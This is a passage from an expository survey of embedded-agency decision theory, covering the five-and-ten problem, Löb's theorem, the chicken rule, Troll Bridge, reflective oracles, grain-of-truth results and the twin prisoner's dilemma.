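Another commenter replied that chess programs do something similar to what the critic rules out. Shannon's complete search is the ideal, and in practice it works well to search a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning. The critic answered that an ideal can have many approximations. For example, ten terms of one well-known series for π give 3.04, while a single term of a series discovered by Ramanujan gives six correct decimal places. Both series converge to π, so convergence can't explain why one is better when you stop early.

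Another reply is that the ideal can help engineers find out why a practical method fails. Working out how a camera is moving through a scene is very hard in full generality, so engineers assume that the scene changes only in certain simple ways, which makes the calculation easier. If the system then makes strange mistakes, they can check those assumptions first, because the ideal shows what they left out.

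The criticism is strongest against Solomonoff induction, which can't be computed in any amount of time. It is weaker against bounded inductive rationality, where $R$ takes only slightly longer than the strategies in $S$. This is like a chess player who consults a slowly growing panel of other players and tracks whose advice works. One could build such a player, although the guarantees still wouldn't cover how well it plays in its first thousand games. The criticism also doesn't affect the possibility results, because even an impractical algorithm shows that a computable reasoner can have accurate beliefs about itself without falling into the liar paradox.

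In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) believed, without proof, that simple designs that would choose perfectly given enough time may be a poor starting point for agents with limited time. They preferred to search for the program that performs best on a given machine. Oesterheld and colleagues reply that such programs are generally hard to find, whereas their own construction works for any list of hypotheses. Searching for the best program also moves the problem from the agent to its designer. As with Orseau and Ring's theory, the designer may be part of the same world and run into the same paradoxes.

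### From logical inductors to embedded agents

A recent research programme uses logical inductors to describe embedded agents instead of prescribing how they should reason. One proposal starts with a predictor whose beliefs control a device in the world, such as a robot arm. The predictor can learn that certain statements come true whenever it expects them to. Under the proposal, these statements are the agent's actions, and its goals are other statements that it considers likely and that depend on its actions.

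The other part concerns the order in which the algorithm lists its traders. Any order produces a logical inductor, but traders near the top influence the early prices far more. Two inductors can therefore both meet the criterion for rationality and still behave differently for a very long time. The programme suggests treating these differences as something like preferences or character.

A bias of this kind would save a real agent effort, because the agent would never consider some ideas. It can't save a logical inductor effort, because the algorithm eventually has to run every trader on the list. A trader with unlimited gains still has unlimited gains after the algorithm divides its orders by a trillion. One proposal is to protect the agent only against traders with short programs. That might make the algorithm easier to approximate, but a trader with a longer program could then exploit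 the agent, even if that trader ran no faster than the others.

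## Reasoning about actions the agent will not take

To choose between actions, an agent has to predict the result of each. Alexei, the video-game player, can imagine every button press and pick the best. Emmy, who is part of the world she is modelling, will make only one choice. If she is going to turn left, any model in which she turns right is false, and a reasoner that can work out what her brain will do can prove that she won't turn right.

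Neither logic nor probability theory offers an obvious way to use such a model. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. As Slepnev (2011) points out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, in a deterministic universe it is therefore true that Santa Claus would have appeared if the agent had acted differently. In probability theory, the chance of an outcome $B$ given an action $A$ is

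$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)},$$

which is 0/0 if the agent is certain that it won't take the action.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and money is all it wants. Demski and Garrabrant write one program for the agent, A, and another for the universe, U:

```
A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of
      "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
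      for x and y in {0, 5, 10}
    if a proof with x > y turns up, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent and the universe are both programs, and each can refer to the other's source code by the same trick that lets a quine print itself. The agent can take 5 or 10, and the universe pays out the amount the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof that taking 5 pays more than taking 10, and takes 10 if it doesn't find one. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes 5, even though it seems that no such proof could exist.

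This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If $\Box P$ means "$P$ is provable", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

In other words, to prove $P$, it is enough to prove that $P$ would be true if it had a proof. Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof.
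2. The agent searches for long enough to find it. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes 5.
3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent doesn't take 10, so "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0" is also true, because its "if" part is false.
5. Therefore, if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. This reasoning uses only the text of the two programs, so the agent's own proof system can carry it out.
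6. By Löb's theorem, $P$ has a proof. The agent finds it and takes 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no mistake that the agent could find by thinking longer. The agent rejects the 10 because it can prove that taking it would pay 0, and it can prove this only because it rejects the 10.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" can also prove $P$. The proof uses a sentence $L$ that means "if $L$ is provable, then $P$". Suppose $L$ has a proof. Then the system can also prove that $L$ has a proof, and these two proofs together give a proof of $P$. By assumption, $P$ is true if it is provable, so if $L$ is provable, then $P$. This is what $L$ means, so we have proved $L$, and because $L$ is provable, $P$ follows.

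### What the argument assumes

The agent must know its own program and the universe's exactly, and it must read "if" in the logician's sense, in which a false statement implies everything. Its proof system must also meet the conditions for Löb's theorem, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists. The system must allow self-referring sentences and be able to prove B from proofs of "if A, then B" and A. Whenever it proves a statement, it must also be able to prove that the statement is provable, and it must be able to prove that it has this property. Ordinary arithmetic meets all these conditions. So do most of the logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists and philosophers use, as long as they allow self-referring sentences.

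The problem also requires an agent that compares its options. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* points out that an agent satisfied with any payoff that meets a fixed threshold avoids it. If the threshold is 7, the agent takes the 5 only after proving that doing so would pay at least 7. That statement can't be true merely because the agent never takes the 5, since proving it makes the agent take the 5 and get only 5. But an agent that keeps a fallback option and looks for something provably better is as vulnerable as one that looks for the best option. The agent in the example works this way, with 10 as its fallback.

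Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making 5 the response to a proof and 10 the default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what each action pays, then take the better action. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses an agent that goes through a list of possible payoffs for each action and records the first one it can prove. The spurious argument can't work for both actions at once, or the agent would prove that it takes both. The argument can make the agent reject the 10 only if the agent knows that it would find a proof of "10 pays 0" before a proof of any other payoff for 10. If the list for action 5 starts with 5 and the list for action 10 starts with 0, the agent takes the 5.

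Looking for short proofs first solves the simple case, since it takes only a line or two to prove that taking the 10 pays 10. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows how this can fail. Suppose the universe performs a long, pointless calculation before it pays out the 10. The proof that taking the 10 pays 10 must now include that calculation, which makes it much longer. The spurious proof can leave the calculation out because the agent never takes the 10, so it stays about the same length.

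### Acting against any proof about one's own action

In 2011 Vladimir Nesov proposed a fix, which Slepnev published with a proof. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. The rule became known as playing chicken with the universe.

In the five-and-ten problem, the universe's code gives an easy proof that taking 10 pays 10. Suppose there were also a proof that taking 10 pays 0. The two proofs together would prove that the agent doesn't take 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take 10, so the proof system would have proved something false. Therefore, if the system proves only true statements, no such second proof exists, and the agent takes 10.

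To apply the rule, the agent has to know when no proof of any length exists. Slepnev therefore gives it an oracle that can tell, which no computer could do. Benson-Tilsen's agent has an oracle too, and he proves that it is guaranteed to take the best action if and only if each of its lists starts with the highest possible payoff. This ordering works like the chicken rule, because an agent that could prove it wouldn't take an action would immediately credit that action with the highest payoff. He finds it unappealing that the agent has to sabotage its knowledge of itself, and he doesn't know whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

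*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that a proof might not mention the action. Suppose the agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and a brain scan proves that it will picture a 5. If it took the 10, it would also picture a 10, and one can derive any payoff for the 10 from this contradiction. An agent with an oracle is safe, because these facts imply that it won't take the 10, and the oracle would report that this is provable. But the objection applies to an agent that searches through proofs one by one. In a discussion under *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant gives the example of an agent that fails to prove "I take 5" but proves "I take 5 and 1 ...".

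Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a more serious difficulty, based on Sam Eisenstat's results. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll under the bridge will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10. The agent gives probability 1 to everything provable and normally takes the action with the higher expected value. However, its chicken rule makes it take any action to which it gives probability zero. The troll counts crossing because of this rule as dumb.

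The agent can now prove that if crossing provably yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. Suppose that crossing provably yields −10 and that the agent crosses. It would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so only the chicken rule could have made it cross. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing yields −10, so it stays where it is.

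In fact, the bridge would have been safe. The agent can't be sure of that, since it can't prove its own logic is consistent, but it should be able to weigh a small risk against a gain of 10. Instead it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion, and it would refuse to cross even if the explosion cost only a millionth of a dollar.

A commenter thought this reasoning sane, since the agent has noticed that it would cross only if something had gone wrong with it. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out what a move leads to before deciding that only a madman would play it. Otherwise the player could reject a good move merely because it would be out of character.

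### Random exploration

Real agents are never completely sure what they will do, because hardware can fail. Demski and Garrabrant explain why this uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning, so it can keep going left without having learned anything about the path on the right.

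A better idea is to make the agent try every action with some small probability $\varepsilon$. It then has real evidence about each action, provided it can't predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and ignore the results.

Garrabrant examined this idea for agents that get their probabilities from a logical inductor, the market of sentences that no fast trader can exploit. He found two obstacles. The first is that nobody can observe the results of untaken actions. Suppose that every day the agent chooses between taking 5, for which it gets 0.5, and taking 10, for which it gets 1. A trader with most of the market's money can bet that the agent will get 0.5 if it takes 5 and nothing if it takes 10. Each bet is void if the agent doesn't take that action. The agent believes the resulting prices and takes 5. The trader's bet on 5 is accurate and its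 false bet on 10 is void, so it loses nothing and can repeat this every day. Some logical inductors therefore lead the agent to keep taking 5 forever.

Exploration makes the trader pay for its absurd bet whenever the agent tries the 10, so the agent learns to take 10 nearly always. But an agent that makes many decisions may eventually explore an action that does irreparable harm. Exploring an action can also have different results from choosing it deliberately. Garrabrant shows this by changing the payoff to

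$$U = \frac{A + 100\,P(A = 5)}{1000},$$

where $A$ is 5 or 10 and $P(A = 5)$ is the market's probability that the agent will take 5. An agent that everyone expects to take 5 gets about 0.105 each time, while one that everyone expects to take 10 gets about 0.01. But the market can't tell when the agent is about to explore, so the probability is the same whichever action it tries. In every comparison, 10 therefore pays 0.005 more than 5. The agent learns to take 10 and loses most of what it could have had.

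Demski and Garrabrant give an everyday version. Someone applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might benefit the candidate, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. But the interviewer would detect a settled habit of stealing and reject the candidate.

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns what the agent has already worked out. Suppose the agent knows a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a powerful predictor doesn't know it. The agent gets 0.005 for taking 5 and 0.01 for taking 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets 0.1 if the predictor is sure that the agent would have taken 5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1, which averages 0.0575. But when the bit is 0, the agent can't get the bonus, and when the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would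 have done had the bit been 0. So it takes 10 in both cases and averages 0.01.

A Bayesian agent can avoid this with updateless decision theory (the UDT in Slepnev's titles), which chooses a complete policy using the probabilities the agent had before it learned the bit. This method doesn't extend to a bit that the agent learned by calculating. A logical inductor's beliefs don't come from updating a prior, so it has no prior to go back to, and nobody knows what should be used instead. This gap matters because an agent that hasn't yet calculated the bit would want to commit itself to the better policy, and so to stop using its own method of choosing.

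Exploration doesn't get the agent across either, if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, until it finds the proof that crossing is bad and never crosses again.

### Evidence and intervention

Philosophers have two main accounts of what it means to ask what an action would lead to. In evidential decision theory, the agent imagines learning that it takes the action and asks what it would then expect. In causal decision theory, the agent imagines an outside intervention that sets the action and leaves everything that doesn't depend on the action unchanged.

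The evidential account suits an embedded agent in one respect, because it treats the agent's action as one more event in the world. Joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions along with its percepts, chooses this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential account partly because today's large predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. But an action can be evidence about its own causes, as in the cosmic ray example. According to *Troll Bridge*, agents that search for proofs make much the same mistake, because they also add the action to what they know and derive what follows.

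*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows how someone could exploit this. An agent that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays. Its overall expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. An agent that always refuses expects to lose only $0.6 million.

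A causal agent refuses to pay, because paying can't undo a scandal. It works this out with a diagram of causes and effects in which its action is a single point. It cuts the arrows leading into that point, sets the action directly and follows the arrows leading out. This restores the separate input for actions that AIXI's programs have. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate model of the world contains no such point, only transistors, and nobody has explained how to find the action among them. A model that leaves out the transistors may also omit the fact that some choices overheat the processor. And if the world contains a copy of the agent, cutting the arrows changes only one of them, although both run the same program.

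Random exploration is a kind of intervention. Gurkenglas, a commenter, suggested giving every action an infinitely small chance, so that the agent never divides by zero. Garrabrant replied that this means giving the agent private random bits and guaranteeing that nothing else in the world depends on them. The guarantee lets the agent work out what its actions cause, but it also separates the agent from its environment again. He then gave an example in which the problem lies outside the agent. Two agents with the same program each choose between 5 and 10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Even an agent that ignores every proof about its own action can prove, by Löb's theorem, that its twin takes 5, and therefore that taking 10 would get it nothing.

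Demski now favours the evidential view. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he argues that one can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose expectations about what an action would lead to differ from its expectations given that it takes the action. He still considers the troll a real problem for evidential agents.

### Whether the puzzle is an artefact

People take the ten-dollar bill without trouble, so the problem may come only from a strange way of programming agents. One commenter asked which part of human choice nobody can formalise. Another, Shmi, suggested that the agent should simply examine its program, see that it takes the ten and stop there, because an agent that acted differently would be a different agent.

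Nesov answered Shmi by asking what the agent should do if the examination shows that it takes the 5. If the agent just accepts this result, the result may be true only because the agent accepted it. Demski says that people may make equally absurd predictions about the option they reject. Someone who knows they will take the 10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the 5." This does no harm, because the 10 is the right choice. But a formal agent can know that it will take the 5 and make an absurd prediction about the 10, which keeps it from finding out that the 10 is better.

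Demski and Garrabrant also concede that the right answer looks obvious partly because we see the problem from outside. We wrote the universe with a gap for the agent and can try different agents in it, which is most of what comparing the options requires. They argue that we can't yet say how an agent inside the world should compare its options, even when it knows everything and only has to pick the larger sum. They don't expect future machines to get stuck on a choice this simple.

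The objection is partly right. The spurious proof needs an agent that acts on proofs about itself, and a simple reinforcement learner doesn't use Löb's theorem. *Troll Bridge* notes that such a learner will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough. But Garrabrant's trader kept an agent taking the 5 without a spurious proof, just because the agent never saw what the 10 would pay. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a related limit for learners that only estimate the value of each action. These learners can't settle on a policy unless every action it chooses is the best one given that the agent has that policy. When the payoff depends on what others expect, taking the 5 is never the best action, because the 10 always adds 0.005. These learners therefore can't settle on always taking the 5, though it would earn them about ten times as much.

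## Agents that predict themselves and each other

Suppose two AIXI agents live in the same world. Each considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that may rise but never fall. No program can approximate AIXI's own choices this way, so neither agent considers any environment that contains an AIXI agent, and each assigns the other a probability of zero. Each still predicts nearly as well as the best program it considers, but neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

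Adding the missing agent to the list may not solve the problem, because what an agent does depends on what it expects, so a new hypothesis can change the agent. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop for two players. Adding player 1's strategy to player 2's list changes player 2's predictions, and perhaps its strategy. If player 2's strategy changes, player 1's list lacks the new strategy, and adding it may change what player 1 does.

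### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin. Alice gets 1 if the sides match, Bob gets 1 if they differ, and the other player gets nothing. Suppose they play forever and each cares only about the current round. Both are Bayesians whose hypotheses are all deterministic, and both break ties by a fixed rule, so their own play is deterministic too.

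Suppose also that each player has the other's real strategy among their hypotheses. After enough rounds, both must predict each other's next move almost perfectly, because wrong hypotheses keep dropping out while the true one stays. Alice then shows the side she expects from Bob, so the coins match. Bob shows the opposite of the side he expects from Alice, so the coins differ. The coins can't both match and differ, so at least one player's hypotheses must leave out the other's strategy. Realizability, which may hold for one agent watching a coin, therefore can't hold for both of these players.

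The players could avoid the contradiction by choosing at random. If each shows heads with 50% probability, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in a single round of matching pennies. But a Bayesian never needs to randomise, and is willing to do so only when exactly indifferent between the options. If Alice thinks that Bob has a 50.1% chance of showing heads, she will show heads every time.

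### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, provided they know their own payoffs, see each other's moves, and give positive probability to how the others really behave. This last condition is called the grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that can meet it. The class must contain the best strategy for any player whose prior covers the class.

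Small classes are easy to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some set round, or until the other player defects if that happens sooner, and defects from then on. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 10 may do best to start in round 9, and that strategy is also in the class. But a player with a prior that covers only this class could never learn to predict an opponent who defects once and then cooperates again, because no strategy in the class does that.

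The class of all strategies is uncountable, so it is too large for any prior to give every member positive weight. For more than twenty years, most results about intermediate classes were proofs that some set of conditions could not be met.

### Reflective oracles

Alice could try to predict Bob by running his program. But if Bob's program predicts Alice by running hers, neither run ever ends. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in William Goldman's *The Princess Bride*, in which Vizzini tries to guess which of two cups holds Westley's poison by working out what Westley expects him to think. Game theorists usually avoid this regress by assuming that the players are already in equilibrium. Demski and Garrabrant dislike this approach because it divides the world into agents and everything else, and treats the agents specially.

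In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way for one program to predict another without running it. They imagined a device, a reflective oracle, that any program can consult. The program gives the oracle the text of some program $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and asks:

> Does $T$, given $x$, output 1 with probability greater than $p$?

$T$ may consult the same oracle. The oracles that computer scientists usually study don't allow this. A halting oracle, for example, can determine whether any ordinary program will halt, but determining whether a program that consults the halting oracle will halt requires a stronger oracle, and so on without end.

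Let $q$ be the probability that $T$ outputs 1. The reflective oracle must answer yes if $p$ is below $q$ and no if $p$ is above $q$. If $p$ equals $q$, it may answer yes with any probability.

The rule for ties prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program $L$ queries the oracle about whether $L$ itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, $L$ never outputs 1, and if it always answers no, $L$ always outputs 1, so the oracle is wrong in both cases. This is the same diagonal argument that the road builders used against the mapmaker.

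Now suppose the oracle answers yes with probability $r$, so that $L$ outputs 1 with probability $1 - r$. If that probability were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and $L$ would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and $L$ would always output 1. So $r$ must be 1/2. $L$ then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which makes the question a tie, and the oracle may answer a tie by flipping a coin.

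A program can estimate any other program's probabilities by asking the oracle several times whether a probability is above a given number. If $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle answers yes for 1/2, no for 3/4, yes for 5/8 and yes for 11/16, so the probability lies between 0.6875 and 0.75. Each further question halves the range. But no number of questions determines the exact value, so no program can reliably detect a tie and act against it.

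Some programs can run forever without any output. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle may then use any $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5 as the probability that $T$ outputs 1, as long as its answers about $T$ agree with one another. So every program counts as making complete predictions, even if it sometimes runs forever.

Alice and Bob can now use the oracle to respond to each other. Alice asks it whether Bob will show heads with probability greater than 1/2. She shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Bob asks the same question about Alice and does the reverse. If Bob were more likely to show heads, Alice would always show heads, so Bob would always show tails. If he were more likely to show tails, Alice would always show tails, so he would always show heads. He must therefore show heads with probability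 exactly 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to Alice. The oracle's coin flips provide this randomness, which neither player had a reason to add.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

It isn't obvious that any device could answer all these questions consistently. The existence proof treats the oracle as an infinite table that lists the chance of a yes to every question and the probability of each output of every program. Any such table can be corrected. Working through one step of every program with the listed chances gives the corrected output probabilities. The corrected chance of a yes is 1 if the listed probability is above $p$, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal. A table is a reflective oracle if correcting it can leave it unchanged.

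For the program $L$, the table entry that matters is $r$, the chance that the oracle answers yes. If $r$ is below 1/2, $L$ outputs 1 more than half the time, so the corrected entry is 1, and if $r$ is above 1/2, the corrected entry is 0. A graph of the corrected entry against $r$ therefore drops from 1 to 0 at $r = 1/2$. When $r$ is exactly 1/2, the tie allows any corrected entry from 0 to 1, so the graph includes a vertical line there. This line crosses the diagonal on which the corrected entry equals $r$, which the graph would otherwise jump past.

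Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in an infinite-dimensional version that Ky Fan published in 1952, guarantees such a crossing for the entire table at once, but the proof doesn't give a way to compute it. The logical induction algorithm uses a related theorem to set its prices, but it handles only finitely many traders each day, so it can search for prices that are close enough.

### A class that contains its own best responses

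Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used their oracle to analyse single-round games. Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor then defined versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI that can consult the oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein supplied the missing step in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They considered the class of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can produce, and proved that for a wide range of priors over this class, such a program can carry out the best strategy.

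Such a program can question the oracle to estimate what each hypothesis predicts, average the predictions, and calculate the reward to expect from each action. Choosing the larger reward is harder than it sounds. Two values that agree to a thousand digits may be equal, or may differ in the next digit. The proof by Wyeth and colleagues solves this with one more question. If actions $a$ and $b$ have values $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ between 0 and 1, the agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

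$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[V(a) - V(b) + 1\bigr]$$

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes $a$. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, but then either action is as good as the other.

An environment in the class can therefore contain agents that use this method. These agents, called reflective AIXI agents, give positive probability to worlds that contain other agents as powerful as themselves.

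Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own version of the problem. They supply the proof, showing that in any computable game that repeats forever, Bayesian players who share an oracle and have priors over the oracle's class eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads or tails at random with nearly equal probability.

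Earlier theorems had suggested this was impossible. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in games like matching pennies, no class of strategies can meet four conditions together. The first is that the players learn to predict each other, and the second is that each always has a nearly best response in the class. The third is that making a simple change to a strategy in the class, such as swapping heads and tails, gives another strategy in the class. The fourth is that every strategy that randomises has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which picks only actions that the random strategy takes with more than some fixed probability.

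The oracle's class does not meet the condition about deterministic counterparts. One of its strategies goes through a list of all programs. In round $t$, it queries the oracle about what the $t$th program would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore disagrees with it completely in at least one round.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty in 2001. If someone adds a tiny random amount to each payoff, the players are almost never exactly indifferent between actions, so they don't randomise. They then either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class has only countably many members, so payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle's answers about programs that never finish are also not fully fixed, and this leeway is enough to make two actions exactly equal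 in value.

The more serious doubt is about the assumption that all the players use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. The assumption matters most in games with several equilibria. Suppose two drivers are approaching each other and will pass safely only if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle can answer their questions consistently if both keep left, and another can do so if both keep right. If one driver used the first oracle and the other used the second, each would choose sensibly but they would crash. Wyeth and colleagues speculate that members of a common culture might have something like a shared oracle.

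### Unknown games and limit-computable strategies

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the rules of their game, but a reflective AIXI agent may not know that there are other players, since they are part of its environment. In that case, Bayesian players may never reach an equilibrium, because a player who considers an action too dangerous to try will not find out that it is safe.

Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, acts on it for long enough to cover all but a small fraction of the future reward it cares about, then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within a given distance of the best response tends to 1, however small the distance. The players need not know the game or how many opponents they have.

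These strategies are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually come as close as you like to the right value, but the program can't determine when they are that close. For example, whether a program halts is limit-computable. You can start with the guess "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if it halts. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but while it is "no", you may not know whether it is final. With a computable quantity, you can ask for an answer to within a thousandth and know when you have it.

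Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had already shown that some, but not all, reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can make successive guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. By this measure, agents that use the limit-computable ones are no less realistic than AIXI, whose exact choices are not limit-computable. But a player in a real game has to move before the guesses have converged, and the convergence theorems don't cover players who act on earlier guesses.

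### Self-AIXI

A reflective oracle also lets an agent include itself among its hypotheses. AIXI doesn't need to predict its own behaviour, because it searches through everything it might do. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this search with prediction. Self-AIXI has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own strategy. On each turn, it takes the action that would bring the most reward if it then behaved as the second set predicts.

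At first, the agent improves on its predicted behaviour by looking only one step ahead, but its self-model learns from the resulting choices. Once the self-model predicts this one-step lookahead, improving on the predicted behaviour amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on. Wyeth and colleagues think people arguably plan like this, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will ultimately follow.

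Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI, provided its real strategy is among its hypotheses about itself. They did not construct a class of hypotheses for which this is true, but Wyeth and colleagues did so with a reflective oracle. The proof also assumes that the self-model doesn't fall much further short of optimal play after an unusual action than after the agent's normal actions. Nobody had shown that any class meets this second condition, and Meulemans and colleagues report that Solomonoff-style mixtures don't.

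### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the world, so its own actions tell it nothing about anyone else. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. In their theory, each hypothesis is a universe, which produces the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. The agent updates its weights on everything that happens, including what it does itself. If it takes action $a$ after history $h$, the weight of universe $\lambda$ changes to

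$$w(\lambda \mid h a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)},$$

where $\lambda(a \mid h)$ is the probability that universe $\lambda$ gives to the action and $\rho(a \mid h)$ is the weighted average over all universes.

Suppose two robots come from the same factory. In one universe, robots from this factory cooperate 90% of the time, and in another they cooperate 10% of the time. A robot that gives these universes equal weight thinks the other robot has a 50% chance of cooperating. If it cooperates, the weight of the first universe rises to 90%, and the other robot's chance of cooperating rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If it defects, that chance falls to 18%. Neither robot influences the other, but each one's choice is evidence about how both of them work.

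If the real universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions about its observations and its own actions converge to the truth. However, Meulemans and colleagues point out that the real universe includes the agent, whose behaviour depends on its prior. Choosing a different prior may therefore change which universe the agent has to learn.

Linked beliefs can make this learning faster. Suppose the agent's strategy has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$ and another agent uses the same strategy. If the first agent treats the two strategies as unrelated, it gives the pair a weight of $2^{-2000}$, so the bound on its total log loss is 2,000 bits. If it gives a 50% probability to the other agent being a copy, the pair has a weight of at least $2^{-1001}$, and the bound falls to about 1,001 bits. These are upper bounds, so the actual losses may be the same. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that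 an agent with linked beliefs predicts at least as well as one without them, on average over all universes weighted by its own prior.

They also argue that such links are natural, because a universe with two copies of an agent takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. A simplicity prior therefore assigns the universe with copies a higher probability.

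### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent might receive these rewards:

| | The other agent cooperates | The other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gives an agent 1 more than cooperating whatever the other agent does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives each of them 1. If the other agent is an exact copy in the same situation, the two will make the same choice. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's therefore cooperates, because it expects 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

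The other agent doesn't have to be an exact copy. Let $p_C$ be the probability that it cooperates given that the first agent does, and $p_D$ the probability that it cooperates given that the first agent defects. Cooperating is then worth $2p_C$, and defecting is worth $3p_D + (1 - p_D) = 1 + 2p_D$. Cooperating is better if

$$p_C - p_D > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For the factory robots, the difference is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Each therefore cooperates, expecting 1.64 instead of 1.36.

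Agents can also discover that they are alike. Meulemans and colleagues describe two identical agents that play this game repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the other's strategy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a strategy from this prior defects in the first $k$ rounds if the opponent does too. After $k$ rounds in which both have defected, the probability that the other agent is a copy is

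$$c_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\,m_k}.$$

In this game $p_C - p_D$ equals $c_k$, so the agents cooperate once $c_k$ is above 50%. Suppose $\alpha$ is 15%, and $m_k$ is 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after two and 1/8 after three. Then $c_k$ rises from 15% to 26%, then 41%, then 59%, so the agents defect in the first three rounds and cooperate from the fourth on.

If the prior instead gave 5% of the weight to strategies that keep defecting against a defector, and $\alpha$ were only 4%, then $c_k$ couldn't rise above about 45%. The same agents would then defect forever, and their predictions would be accurate.

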